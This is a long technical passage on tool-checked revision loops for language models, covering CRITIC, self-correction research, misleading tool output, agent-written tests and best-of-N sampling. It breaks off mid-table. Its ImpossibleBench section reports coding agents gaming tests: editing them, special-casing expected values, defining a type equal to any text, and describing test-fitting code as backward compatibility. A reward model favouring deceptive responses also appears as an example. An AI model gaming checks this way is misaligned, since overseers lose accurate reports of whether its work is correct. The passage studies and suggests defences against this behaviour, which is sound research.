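In the maths experiment, the model wrote a short Python program to solve each word problem. An interpreter ran it and returned either an error message or the program's answer. The model could then revise the program up to four times, stopping when two revisions in a row gave the same result. GSM8K contains grade-school problems, SVAMP has simpler ones, and TabMWP has problems about tables. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

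| Model and method | GSM8K | SVAMP | TabMWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, first program | 72.5 | 82.0 | 75.0 |
| ChatGPT, CRITIC without interpreter | 77.0 | 82.0 | 87.0 |
| ChatGPT, CRITIC with interpreter | 78.2 | 83.3 | 89.0 |
| text-davinci-003, first program | 70.1 | 84.0 | 64.6 |
| text-davinci-003, CRITIC without interpreter | 68.3 | 80.7 | 84.9 |
| text-davinci-003, CRITIC with interpreter | 72.2 | 80.7 | 87.6 |

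ChatGPT gained 7.0 points on average with the interpreter and 5.5 without it, so most of the improvement did not come from the tool. On TabMWP, text-davinci-003 gained 23.0 points with the interpreter and 20.3 without. On SVAMP, the model lost 3.3 points either way. The interpreter changed whether the score rose or fell only on GSM8K, where text-davinci-003 improved with it and got worse without it. That result is slightly uncertain, because an appendix gives the score with the interpreter as 71.2 instead of 72.2.

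The 23-point gain on TabMWP probably came from making a second attempt with worked critiques in the prompt. Tests of a tool-checked loop should therefore include a run of the same loop without the tool's output, because a comparison with the first draft alone can't separate the interpreter's effect from that of the second attempt.

The interpreter added so little because most of ChatGPT's wrong programs ran normally and gave believable answers. On the 1,319 GSM8K problems, 363 programs were wrong at first, and 281 of them were of this kind. Another 61 ran but produced an unreasonable value, such as a negative count, and only 21 had syntax errors or crashed. CRITIC fixed 35 of the 61 unreasonable results (57%) but only 75 of the 281 believable ones (27%).

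One problem that CRITIC solved was to find how many guests would make two party venues cost the same. The first charges $200 plus $5 a head for food, and the second charges $25 a head, so the answer is 10. The model's first program crashed, and its second returned 6.67. The model rejected this result because the number of guests must be whole, and its next program returned 10. A wrong formula that happened to return 8 would have passed this check. In a problem about a dance class, the program returned 55% when the right answer was 60%, and the model accepted 55 because it lies between 0 and 100. It then wrote a different program anyway, which returned 60. If the system had followed step 3 of the algorithm, it would have returned 55.

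### Toxic text and the Perspective API

The third tool was the Perspective API, a free Google service that scores text for toxicity. Gou and colleagues had each model continue 1,000 non-toxic prompts, 25 times per prompt. The API returned an overall score and scores for six attributes, such as insult and threat. Software turned the highest of these into a critique such as "The text has 39% toxicity of insult". The model could revise up to four times, stopping once the overall score fell below 10%.

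The main measure was the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations had a toxicity score above 50%. CRITIC lowered this share from 0.192 to 0.040 for ChatGPT and from 0.210 to 0.045 for text-davinci-003. All of the improvement in this experiment depended on the tool, because when the models had to estimate the toxicity scores themselves, the shares rose slightly above their starting values, to 0.223 and 0.227.

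However, the same API also graded the results, so toxicity scores were almost certain to fall as long as the model could change the text at all. In one printed example, the model changed "was killed" to the meaningless "was down it", which lowered the score from 0.339 to 0.255 and counted as a reduction. Such nonsense was probably uncommon, because the revised text stayed about as fluent on average, as measured with another language model. Finding out how much toxicity the loop removed would require human readers or a second classifier that had played no part in the revision.

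Gou and colleagues concluded that CRITIC performs about as well as trained methods. They compared it with two reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and Quark, and with Self-Correct, which trains a separate model to rewrite text. All three used Perspective scores in training.

| Method | Model | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | GPT-2 | 0.520 | 0.044 | 92% |
| Quark | GPT-2 | 0.520 | 0.035 | 93% |
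| Self-Correct | GPT-2 | 0.520 | 0.026 | 95% |
| CRITIC | text-davinci-003 | 0.210 | 0.045 | 79% |
| CRITIC | ChatGPT | 0.192 | 0.040 | 79% |

The final scores are close, but Gou and colleagues took the figures for the trained methods from earlier work on GPT-2, a much weaker model that started out more than twice as toxic by this measure. The trained methods reduced toxicity by a larger percentage, but that doesn't show they work better, because the last few toxic outputs may be harder to remove. The claim of parity remains untested. A fair test would apply PPO and CRITIC to the same model and grade both with an independent judge.

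The original experiment will soon be impossible to repeat because it depends on Perspective API. *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service will shut down after 31 December 2026, without direct help for users who need to migrate. A loop that relies on a hosted classifier stops working when the owner withdraws the classifier, and its results can shift if the owner retrains the classifier without notice. A tool that the developer can run locally and keep at a fixed version is safer.

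### Scores that depend on knowing the answer

In Gou and colleagues' tables, the highest CRITIC scores often have a star. The star marks runs in what researchers call an oracle setting, where the software compared each draft with the correct answer and sent only the wrong drafts for revision. A deployed system cannot work this way, because it would not need to revise if it had the correct answers.

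With the oracle, ChatGPT's average gain in question answering rose from 7.7 to 12.4 F1, and its GSM8K score rose from 78.2 to 83.9. Part of the GSM8K difference comes from leaving correct drafts unchanged. The ordinary loop broke 41 correct programs, which lowered its score by 3.1 points. The other 2.6 points presumably come from the oracle ending the loop as soon as a revision happens to be correct. The starred scores are best read as an estimate of what CRITIC could achieve with a perfect verifier.

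The comparison with rejection sampling has the same limitation. In rejection sampling, the model wrote several new answers from scratch, and the software kept the one that best matched the reference. Starred CRITIC beat this by 3.3 points of exact match for ChatGPT and 4.5 for text-davinci-003, averaged over the three question-answering datasets. Gou and colleagues took this as evidence that critiques guide the model to better answers, which is plausible because the critiques contain search results that fresh samples lack. For the open-weight model Llama-2-13B, however, rejection sampling scored 3.5 points higher. Because both methods used the correct answers, the comparison does not show whether revision would beat best-of-N with a reward model choosing the answer.

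### When revision raises accuracy

A loop that cannot see the correct answers will fix some wrong drafts and spoil some right ones. Suppose a share a of first drafts is right, the loop fixes a fraction f of the wrong drafts, and it spoils a fraction s of the right ones. Accuracy then changes by

f(1 − a) − s·a

which is positive only if a is below f/(f + s). On GSM8K, CRITIC fixed 117 of ChatGPT's 363 wrong programs (f = 0.32) and spoiled 41 of the 956 right ones (s = 0.043). At those rates, the loop helps a model that starts below about 88% and harms one that starts above it. ChatGPT started at 72.5%.

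Newer models start with higher accuracy, so they have less to gain. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested eleven correction methods on newer models, using about 100 questions from each dataset. Averaged over the models, CRITIC raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, from 80.0% to 81.8%. On GSM8K it lowered accuracy from 86.5% to 77.5%, so it must have changed at least one in ten right answers to wrong ones. Tie and colleagues do not explain the loss, which may have more to do with their implementation than with the method itself. Even so, the gains reported in 2023 do not automatically carry over to newer models. Across all the methods, they found only marginal gains for reasoning models, which learn in training to check their own work at length before answering.

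Search-based fact checking did better in the same benchmark. RARR, a method from 2022, searches for evidence about a draft and edits whatever the evidence contradicts. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three difficult datasets, it corrected 47.1% of wrong answers and made 4.5% of right ones wrong, so it would break even at a starting accuracy of 91%. Chain-of-Verification, in which the model checks its draft without an outside source, corrected 40.8% and made 7.5% wrong, so it would break even at 84%. Search did not help correct answers on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, where RARR corrected 30.7% of errors and Chain-of-Verification 31.6%. A short web extract probably helps little when the difficulty is in the reasoning.

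### Coding agents and their tests

The models in the CRITIC experiments are obsolete, but using tools to check and revise a model's output has become routine in software development. A coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, changes a program, runs tests, reads the errors and tries again. A project's existing test suite is a fairly good verifier, but it often does not cover a newly reported bug, so agents also write their own tests.

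Tests that agents write themselves seem to help less than one might expect. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) analysed 5,000 runs in which six models tried to resolve software issues reported on GitHub. Prompts that encouraged or discouraged new test files often changed whether agents wrote them, but made no statistically significant difference to how many issues the agents resolved. For three models, the prompts substantially changed the number of calls or tokens used. The agents also printed values for inspection more often than they wrote checks that could fail, so many of their tests were not verifiers in the strict sense.

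One likely reason is that the tests are often wrong. *REAgent* (2026) counted a test as correct if it reproduced the reported bug in the old code and passed once the developers' fix was applied. Only 13% of the tests that models wrote without special guidance met this standard. REAgent's more elaborate procedure raised the figure to between 23% and 46%, depending on the benchmark and the model, and the paper reports that even imperfect tests improved its overall results. Still, an agent that revises its code to pass a wrong test may break working code.

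### Proof checkers

Proof assistants come closer to an ideal verifier. Lean, the one most often used with language models, accepts a proof only if every step follows, so a false theorem cannot pass, though a person may have translated the original problem into Lean incorrectly. When a proof fails, Lean returns an error message, the line where the error occurred and the goal state, which lists what remains to be proved at that point. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026) presents a dataset of 260,000 repairs based on this feedback.

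*OProver* (2026) measured the effect of this feedback on a model with 8 billion parameters. With several rounds of feedback, the model solved 91.8% of the competition problems in MiniF2F, compared with 87.7% without feedback. On the much harder PutnamBench, it solved 9.0% with feedback and 5.7% without. The runs without feedback stopped after the first round of 32 attempts, so they may have used less computation, and some of the gain may come from additional attempts rather than feedback.

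*Prover Agent* (2025) addresses that objection by comparing revision with continued sampling. Fresh attempts stopped producing new proofs after about 80. Switching to revision from Lean's feedback after 50 or 100 attempts raised the success rate further. But when revision began after only 1 or 10 attempts, the system did worse than with fresh attempts alone, even after 100 revisions. A bad first draft apparently limits later revisions, so it is worth sampling a fair number of drafts before revising one.

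### Choosing a tool

A developer choosing a tool can first collect about a hundred of the system's wrong answers and count how many the tool could detect. An interpreter, for example, would have flagged only 21 of ChatGPT's 363 wrong maths programs outright. If most of the system's errors are believable wrong answers, the developer needs a tool that provides some information about the right answer, such as a second way of calculating it.

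Developers should also measure how often the check itself is wrong, using drafts already known to be right or wrong. Gou and colleagues did this for ChatGPT's verdicts on its own answers. With search, the verdicts were correct for 73.0% of AmbigNQ answers, 76.5% of HotpotQA answers and 88.2% of TriviaQA answers. Without search, they were correct for 62.5%, 54.0% and 83.8%. On TriviaQA, 86.4% of the answers were right, so a check that approved everything would have been more accurate than the model's verdicts without search and nearly as accurate as its verdicts with search. Developers should therefore count wrongly approved and wrongly rejected drafts separately, because a wrongly approved draft goes straight to the user, while a wrongly rejected one exposes a good answer to an unnecessary revision.

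The tool's message should also be specific enough to act on. *The Lighthouse of Language* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested different kinds of feedback on a small Llama model in three simulated environments: online shopping, school science and crafting items in Minecraft. The model averaged 12.7 without feedback, 10.2 with its own critiques, 23.6 with numerical scores from a trained scorer and 32.3 with written critiques from GPT-4o. This is only moderate evidence that written feedback works better than numerical scores, because the scores did better than GPT-4o's critiques in shopping (30.4 against 17.8), and the scorer and GPT-4o differ in more than the form of their feedback.

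A more detailed message can also save money even when it doesn't prevent mistakes. *ShannonProver* (2026) gave an agent that writes cryptographic proofs a fuller description of the state of each proof. The agent still made mistakes on its first try, but it spent much less of its budget recovering from them. The error rate alone doesn't show this saving, so it makes sense to record the cost per solved task as well.

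### When to stop

In all three CRITIC experiments, two or three rounds of correction usually produced most of the improvement. Each extra round adds delay and may introduce an error into a correct draft, so two or three rounds is a reasonable starting limit. One round is often enough where the first correction produces most of the improvement.

Within that limit, the loop should stop when a draft passes a check the developer has found reliable. It should also stop when the answer no longer changes, although an unchanged answer can still be wrong. The system should check the last revision too, which CRITIC's algorithm does not do, and keep every earlier draft with its result. In the Darwin Awards example, the third revision scored 0.629 for toxicity, almost twice the original text's score. A system that returned the draft with the lowest API score would have avoided that, but it would have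 chosen the version with "was down it".

A developer can set the limit on revision rounds by running the loop on labelled cases and counting how many wrong answers each round corrects and how many right answers it makes wrong. The limit should be the last round in which corrections clearly outnumber new errors. The developer then needs to confirm the gain on cases that weren't used to set the limit.

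## Finding out why a revision loop fails

A revision loop can fail to improve a system's answers for several reasons. The model may have only its own judgement to rely on. The tool may return wrong information, or the model may fail to act on correct information. The check may also accept bad work, which is harder to notice because the measured score rises. Each cause needs a different remedy, so adding rounds or rewording the prompt may not help, and the cause can't be identified from the final score alone.

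### No outside information

In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its answer using only its own judgement. The best-known version is Self-Refine, in which one model drafts, criticises and rewrites. Madaan and colleagues introduced it in 2023 and claimed that a model could often give itself useful feedback even when its first output fell short. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give Self-Refine's average gain across tasks as 20%, but call its gains in mathematical reasoning modest.

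In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, published later in 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues tested two rounds of self-correction on GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and HotpotQA. They found that it often brought no consistent improvement without good outside feedback. Voting among sampled answers could do better than self-correction when the number of samples matched the number of correction steps. By 2024 researchers were asking when models can correct their mistakes, and a survey by Kamoi and colleagues stressed the quality of the feedback.

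A revision loop can fail because the model doesn't recognise a correct answer. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) gave GPT-4 up to 15 rounds to solve puzzles and judge its own solutions. One task was to colour the points of a small graph so that no two linked points share a colour. In a separate test of its judgement, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, and the loop lowered its accuracy from 16% to 2%. In Blocksworld, where the model plans how to rearrange stacked blocks, it rejected only 15% of correct plans, and self-critique raised accuracy from 40% to 55%.

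Reasoning models can also lose accuracy when they revise their answers. Wan and colleagues gave two of them one round of Self-Refine on five sets of puzzles and maths problems. Mean accuracy fell from 73% to 70% for OpenAI's o3-mini and from 69% to 61% for DeepSeek-R1. The largest drop was in Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 84.7% to 52.0% because it fixed a third of its wrong answers but changed 45% of its right ones to wrong ones. At those rates, the loop would raise accuracy only for a model that started below 43%.

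Wan and colleagues got better results with their method, which also uses no outside information. The model restates the task as a general template that lists its variables, constraints and type, then answers again. Mean accuracy rose to 78% for o3-mini and 72% for DeepSeek-R1. But the gain may have little to do with correction, since a model that received the template before its first attempt might have done just as well. Some of the tests were also small. The two sets from AIME, a school mathematics competition, have 30 questions each, so a single answer changes the score by 3.3 points.

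*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a larger test, gave a similar result. It tested 34 models on 1,000 difficult problems, from bar-exam essays to statistics. Each problem had a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and GPT-4.1 judged whether a response met them. The models could revise up to four times, either unaided or with a list of the criteria they had missed. The table gives the percentage of responses that met every criterion.

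| Model | First answer | After unaided revision | After guided revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

Guided revision is an oracle setting here because its feedback came from the same checklist used to grade the result. Even so, the gap between the last two columns is large enough to need explaining. Either the models could not find their faults, or they found them but could not fix them.

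To separate the two explanations, Lee and colleagues gave models the whole checklist without marking which criteria they had missed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 29.5% to 75.8%, and Llama-3.1-70B's from 4.7% to 48.2%. These models could fix many of their faults once they had been told what a good answer required. Some of the gain may come from checklist items that give away part of the solution, since most of the checklists were derived from reference answers. When models received feedback on only half of the criteria, they addressed those but still struggled with the rest.

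Unaided revision worked in some cases, such as law, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points. DeepSeek-R1, however, used 69.7% fewer reasoning tokens after its first answer and mostly confirmed what it had already written.

These models date from 2025 or earlier. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revision with and without user feedback on 1,000 naturally occurring cases. A large model resolved the user's complaint in 70% of cases without seeing it and in 89% after seeing it. For a small model, the figures were 26% and 53%. Resolving one complaint is easier than meeting ten criteria at once, which may explain the large model's high rate without feedback. Still, the complaint gave both models information they could not reliably infer.

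A revision loop can fail because the model doesn't know what to fix. A developer can test for this by running the loop without the tool's output, as in the CRITIC experiments, or by listing the requirements of a good answer in the revision prompt. If listing the requirements makes the score jump, this was the cause, and the requirements probably belong in the original prompt.

### Wrong information

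A faulty tool can leave a system worse off than having no tool. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured this by keeping an agent's prompt, actions and decoding settings the same and changing only whether its tool returned correct evidence, misleading evidence or no evidence. In HotpotQA, the misleading evidence was paragraphs that the agent had not asked for. In GSM8K, it was calculator results that were off by about 10%. The scores are F1 for HotpotQA and accuracy for GSM8K and FEVER, a fact-checking test.

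| Test and model | Correct evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| GSM8K with calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

The tool looks better in every row if you compare only the first two columns. The third column shows what happens when the same agent keeps getting bad results. These models are old, and the losses may be smaller for current ones, but the comparison is easy to repeat.

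Text can mislead a model even when it's on topic. When Qwen2.5-7B received paragraphs on the right topic that didn't support the answer, it scored 9.5, less than half its score with no evidence. A single bad result did much less damage. When only the first search misled the model and later searches worked, it scored 39.1, compared with 44.8 when it had good evidence throughout.

Some of the loss probably came from agents that never reached an answer. The score of 11.0 on FEVER is far below what guessing among a few labels would give. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its eight permitted steps when given misleading evidence. Counting unanswered questions separately from wrong answers would help distinguish agents that keep searching until they run out of steps from agents that believe a false page.

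Zhang and colleagues tried two simple repairs. Warning the agent in its prompt about unreliable tools helped modestly. The other repair was a filter that repeated each query and accepted only consistent results. With Qwen2.5-7B at high corruption, it rejected nearly all the bad evidence, but the score improved only a little because the model then had to answer from memory. The filter made results worse for Llama-3.1-8B, which could answer few of the questions from memory. Rejecting bad evidence helps only if the system has a better alternative, such as a second source or the option of declining to answer. Expressing doubt did not protect the model either, since runs in which Qwen2.5-7B hedged more in its first step failed more often.

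Models can accept a wrong result even when they are able to recognise it as wrong. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, had twelve models judge proposed answers in one set of trials and solve the same problems with those answers in view in another. On problems with logical constraints, the models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong answers that they had correctly rejected. Kawada and Kellis describe the influence of a tool's answer v, compared with any other answer y, as

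log[p(v)/p(y)] = w · log[q(v)/q(y)] + φ

Here q is the model's distribution over answers before it sees the tool's answer, p is the distribution afterwards, w is the weight on the model's earlier beliefs, and φ is the strength of the push towards the tool's answer. A model that followed Bayes' rule would have w = 1. In the arithmetic tests, w lay between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models gave too little weight to their earlier beliefs. Suppose a model initially gives the right answer a probability of 90% and the tool's wrong answer 1%, and φ is 3. If we count only those two answers, the wrong one ends up with a probability of 18% at w = 1 and 77% at w = 0.4.

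According to the formula, a wrong answer is also more persuasive if the model already finds it plausible. For example, 4 × 28 + 15 is 127. A calculator that returns 137 may do more harm than one that returns 138, because 137 has the right last digit and is a mistake the model might make on its own. A second copy of the same model is therefore likely to be a poor source of evidence, since it tends to make the same mistakes.

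A developer can measure how vulnerable the system is to misleading tool results by replacing the results with plausible errors and comparing the score with that of a run in which the tool returns nothing. To find out how often the tool misleads the system in practice, the developer has to read the tool's messages in a sample of failed cases.

### Correct information that the model does not act on

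Sometimes the model fails even when the feedback messages are correct. Jiang, Liu and colleagues studied this in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), using tasks that software can check exactly. In the length tasks, the model had to write a text with a given number of words while keeping certain phrases. The word tasks required particular words, sometimes in particular positions. The combined tasks set a number of sentences along with banned words or a length limit for each sentence. After every draft, software reported all the remaining faults.

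Nineteen models attempted 480 tasks of each kind, with up to eight revisions per task. For seven of the models, the table gives the percentage of tasks each one solved.

| Model | Length | Words | Combined | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
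| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0 | 65.4 | 98.5 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 15.6 | 43.3 | 70.6 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

The problem has almost disappeared for the two best models on tasks of this kind. Among the other models, neither size nor age predicts success very well. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, did better on average than the much newer Qwen3.7 Plus.

The gap between Llama and Qwen3 14B came from how they revised, not from the quality of their first drafts. Jiang, Liu and colleagues had pairs of models revise the same drafts on 240 length tasks. Starting from Llama's drafts, Llama succeeded in 76.2% of cases and Qwen in 17.1%. Starting from Qwen's drafts, Llama succeeded in 84.6% and Qwen in 15.8%.

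The team also kept a draft fixed and varied how many words they asked the model to add or remove. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged when asked to remove up to 10 words or add up to 20. Qwen3 32B sometimes cut too much when asked to shorten a text and added too little when asked to lengthen one. Larger Qwen3 models were not consistently more exact than smaller ones.

Depending on the task, 79% to 90% of failed runs contained an exact copy of an earlier draft, and more than half of the failed runs on the length task ended with the same draft three times in a row. Runs on the length task with more repetition by the fourth revision were much less likely to succeed later, even after allowing for how far the current draft was from its target. Repetition is therefore an easily detected sign that another round is unlikely to help, though this doesn't show that it causes failure.

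When a model begins to repeat itself, one remedy is to delete the earlier drafts and messages so that it sees only the latest ones. Jiang, Liu and colleagues tried this on length tasks. The chance that the next draft would break the repetition rose by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 49 for GLM-4 9B. Final success rose much less, by 10.8 points to 21.7% for Llama and by 5.0 points to 8.3% for GLM. With other models and tasks, the change in the chance of breaking the repetition ranged from −61 to +36 points. A developer who tries this can judge it better by how many tasks the system finishes than by how different the next draft looks.

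Correcting a chain of reasoning is harder than correcting a word count. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this harder task on maths, science and general knowledge problems. The solvers, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three Llama models, had up to ten attempts at each problem. GPT-4.1 mini was given the correct answer, along with the full solution if there was one, and explained the solver's mistake without revealing the answer. This was another oracle setting, because the loop continued only after wrong answers.

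Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four attempts and then levelled off. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues compared the models' accuracy with that of an ideal solver that made full use of the feedback. Even the best models stayed 15% to 25% below that target on AIME 2024 and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA. o4-mini then classified the problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run with and without extended reasoning, had never solved. On the four tests reported, it attributed 63% to 100% of them to the solver failing to take in clear and accurate feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample.

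The team calls this resistance, but the label may cover two different problems. On multiple-choice questions, models often stayed with one or two options even after feedback showed they were wrong, which does look like ignoring the feedback. On a task that applied base-16 multiplication rules to ordinary numbers, no model got above 20% in ten attempts. The models may have tried to follow the feedback on that task but been unable to do the arithmetic.

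Blocking repeated answers improved the results of two Llama 4 models, though they still fell short of the target. In each round, the model generated 25 answers, and software discarded any the model had already tried and picked one of the rest at random. Raising the temperature each round, without discarding any answers, had little effect.

To test for this cause, a developer can collect failed cases, confirm by hand that the feedback was correct and complete, and then give the same drafts and feedback to a different model. If that model fixes the drafts, it should take over the revising. If it also fails, the feedback may be too vague, or the task may be too hard for both models. Software should compare each draft with the earlier ones and start over or switch models when it finds an exact repeat.

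### A check that passes bad work

A loop can also satisfy its check without producing a good answer. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often coding agents pass tests that no correct program can pass. They took problems from two benchmarks, SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, and made the tests contradict the written specification. They either changed one expected value, for instance from 2 to 3, or added a second test that required a different result for the same input. They instructed the agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone and stop if a test was wrong, so every pass violated the instructions.

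On SWE-bench, where problems involve editing real software projects with many files, GPT-5 passed 76% of the problems with one changed value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On LiveCodeBench, which has shorter problems, it passed only 2.9% of those with one changed value.

Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected a particular test and returned the expected value, or that counted calls to a function so the second call could return a different result. In one case, GPT-5 defined a data type that was equal to any text, so two contradictory comparisons both passed.

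The prompt made a large difference on LiveCodeBench. With contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed up to 92% of the problems under loose instructions, but only 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain any faulty test. OpenAI's o3 still passed 33% with the same instruction. On SWE-bench, GPT-5's pass rate was 54% with a strict prompt and 66% with a looser one.

Zhong and colleagues found that allowing several submissions, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average pass rate from 80% to 83% on the original SWE-bench problems and from 33% to 38% on versions whose tests contradict the task description. Some of the gain from more rounds of revision may therefore come from programs that merely fit the tests.

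Letting agents submit a phrase that asked for human help cut GPT-5's rate on the contradictory SWE-bench problems from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero but reduced performance on the original problems. Making the tests read-only avoided that loss and stopped agents from editing them, but agents could still write code to fit the tests.

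Using another model to review the agent's work is less reliable on large projects. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 detected 86% to 89% of the violations on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In one case that Claude Opus 4 missed, the task was to replace outdated option names in a database tool, but the altered test required the tool to prefer an outdated name. The agent wrote code to match the test and described this as backward compatibility.

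These models are from 2025, and few real test suites contradict their specification so directly, so the percentages don't estimate how often agents exploit ordinary tests. They are still a warning for loops that depend on tests the agent wrote, because those tests are often wrong.

A developer can detect this cause by adding impossible tasks to the evaluation and counting every pass as a failure. A second set of tests, which the agent never sees, can catch programs that pass only the visible tests. If the loop uses a check other than tests, the developer can try that check on a collection of bad answers that look good.

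### Control runs

A loop's gain over the first draft may come from the extra attempts, as with CRITIC's maths programs. Stechly and colleagues tested this by comparing revision with resampling, in which GPT-4 answered the original question again without seeing its earlier attempts. Both methods used an exact checker to decide when to stop. Revision had up to 15 rounds. The table gives the percentage of 100 problems solved.

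| Task | One attempt | Told only "wrong" | Told the first error | 15 fresh attempts | 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 72 |
| Blocksworld with disguised terms | 4 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

In three of the four tasks, 25 fresh attempts solved slightly more problems than either kind of feedback, though differences of a few points mean little with 100 problems. Detailed feedback clearly beat fresh attempts only in Blocksworld, where GPT-4 solved 87% of problems when told the first error, compared with 72% with fresh attempts and 60% with feedback that gave no details. Perhaps GPT-4 could keep the part of the plan that came before the error.

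A revision loop costs more than the same number of fresh attempts, because the model rereads its earlier drafts in every round. Suppose the question takes 500 tokens, each draft 400 and each message 100. Over 15 attempts, a loop that keeps its full history reads 60,000 tokens, while fresh attempts read 7,500. Both write 6,000. At GPT-6 Sol's prices, the loop costs 18 cents, which would pay for 36 fresh attempts. Caching would narrow the gap, so it is better to compare the two methods by their actual bills than by the number of rounds.

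| Control run | What to keep the same | Result that reveals a problem |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | Prompt and number of rounds | It matches the full loop, so the tool adds nothing |
| Corrupted feedback | Prompt, rounds and message format | It falls below the run with no feedback, so the model relies too much on the tool |
| Fresh attempts | Total cost and final check | It matches the full loop, so revision adds nothing |

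In the run with no feedback, the tool must not decide when to stop, because asking for another revision only after a wrong answer would reveal to the model that the answer was wrong. But with fresh attempts, the system does need the tool to pick out a correct answer. When Stechly and colleagues instead took the most common of 15 answers, accuracy was 6%, 14%, 42% and 4% on the four tasks, about the same as with one attempt.

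All the runs should use the same questions, so that the developer can count those that only one method gets right. Suppose that, out of 300 questions, 30 are right only with the loop and 15 only with fresh attempts. The loop leads by 15 questions, or 5 percentage points. If the methods were equally good, the standard error of that lead would be √(30 + 15), or about 6.7 questions. The lead is more than twice that, so it is probably real but worth confirming on a new set of questions.

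## Sampling many responses and choosing one

A system that makes several fresh attempts has to return one of them. In the puzzle experiments, an exact checker was used to select it, and with such a checker extra samples can only help. If each response has a 5% chance of being correct, 64 independent samples contain at least one correct response 96% of the time. But most requests have no exact checker, so the system has to use a reward model to choose, and the reward model's mistakes matter more as the number of samples grows.

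### The best-of-N procedure

1. Send the same prompt to the frozen model N times, at a temperature above zero so that the responses differ.
2. Score every response with the reward model.
3. Return the response with the highest score.

If scores are continuous, so that two responses never tie, the N candidates and one fresh sample are each equally likely to have the highest score. The fresh sample therefore beats all the candidates with probability 1/(N+1), and the chosen response outscores it with probability N/(N+1).

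The KL divergence from π_ref follows from how much best-of-N changes each response's probability. If a response scores higher than a share u of π_ref's responses, best-of-N multiplies its probability by N·u^(N−1), according to *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024). With N = 4, a median-scoring response becomes half as likely and one at the very top becomes four times as likely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this multiplier over the chosen responses. For these responses, ln u averages −1/N, so the KL divergence is ln N − (N−1)/N.

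| N | Chance of outscoring a fresh sample | KL divergence at most (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 3.17 |

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the KL formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. For a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other, the KL divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N becomes, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when every response is very unlikely, as with long essays, but can be far off for short answers that the model often repeats.

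The three responses to the prompt from the discussion of RLHF had probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Best-of-4 returns them 13%, 53% and 34% of the time, which gives an average reward of 1.21 and a KL divergence of 0.52 nats, below the bound of 0.64. The optimal distribution π* reaches the same average reward with a divergence of 0.47 nats, so best-of-4 is slightly less efficient than the ideal on this prompt.

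### When the score rises and quality falls

The arithmetic so far concerns the reward model's score, which can differ from true quality. As an invented example, suppose a model produces three kinds of response to a prompt.

| Kind of response | Share of samples | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | 70% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 29% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Deceptive | 1% | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Best-of-N returns a mediocre response only if all N samples are mediocre, which has probability 0.7^N. It returns a deceptive response whenever at least one of the N is deceptive, which has probability 1 − 0.99^N. The expected true value is therefore 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.99^N − 0.4 × 0.7^N.

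| N | Average score | Expected true value | Deceptive responses returned |
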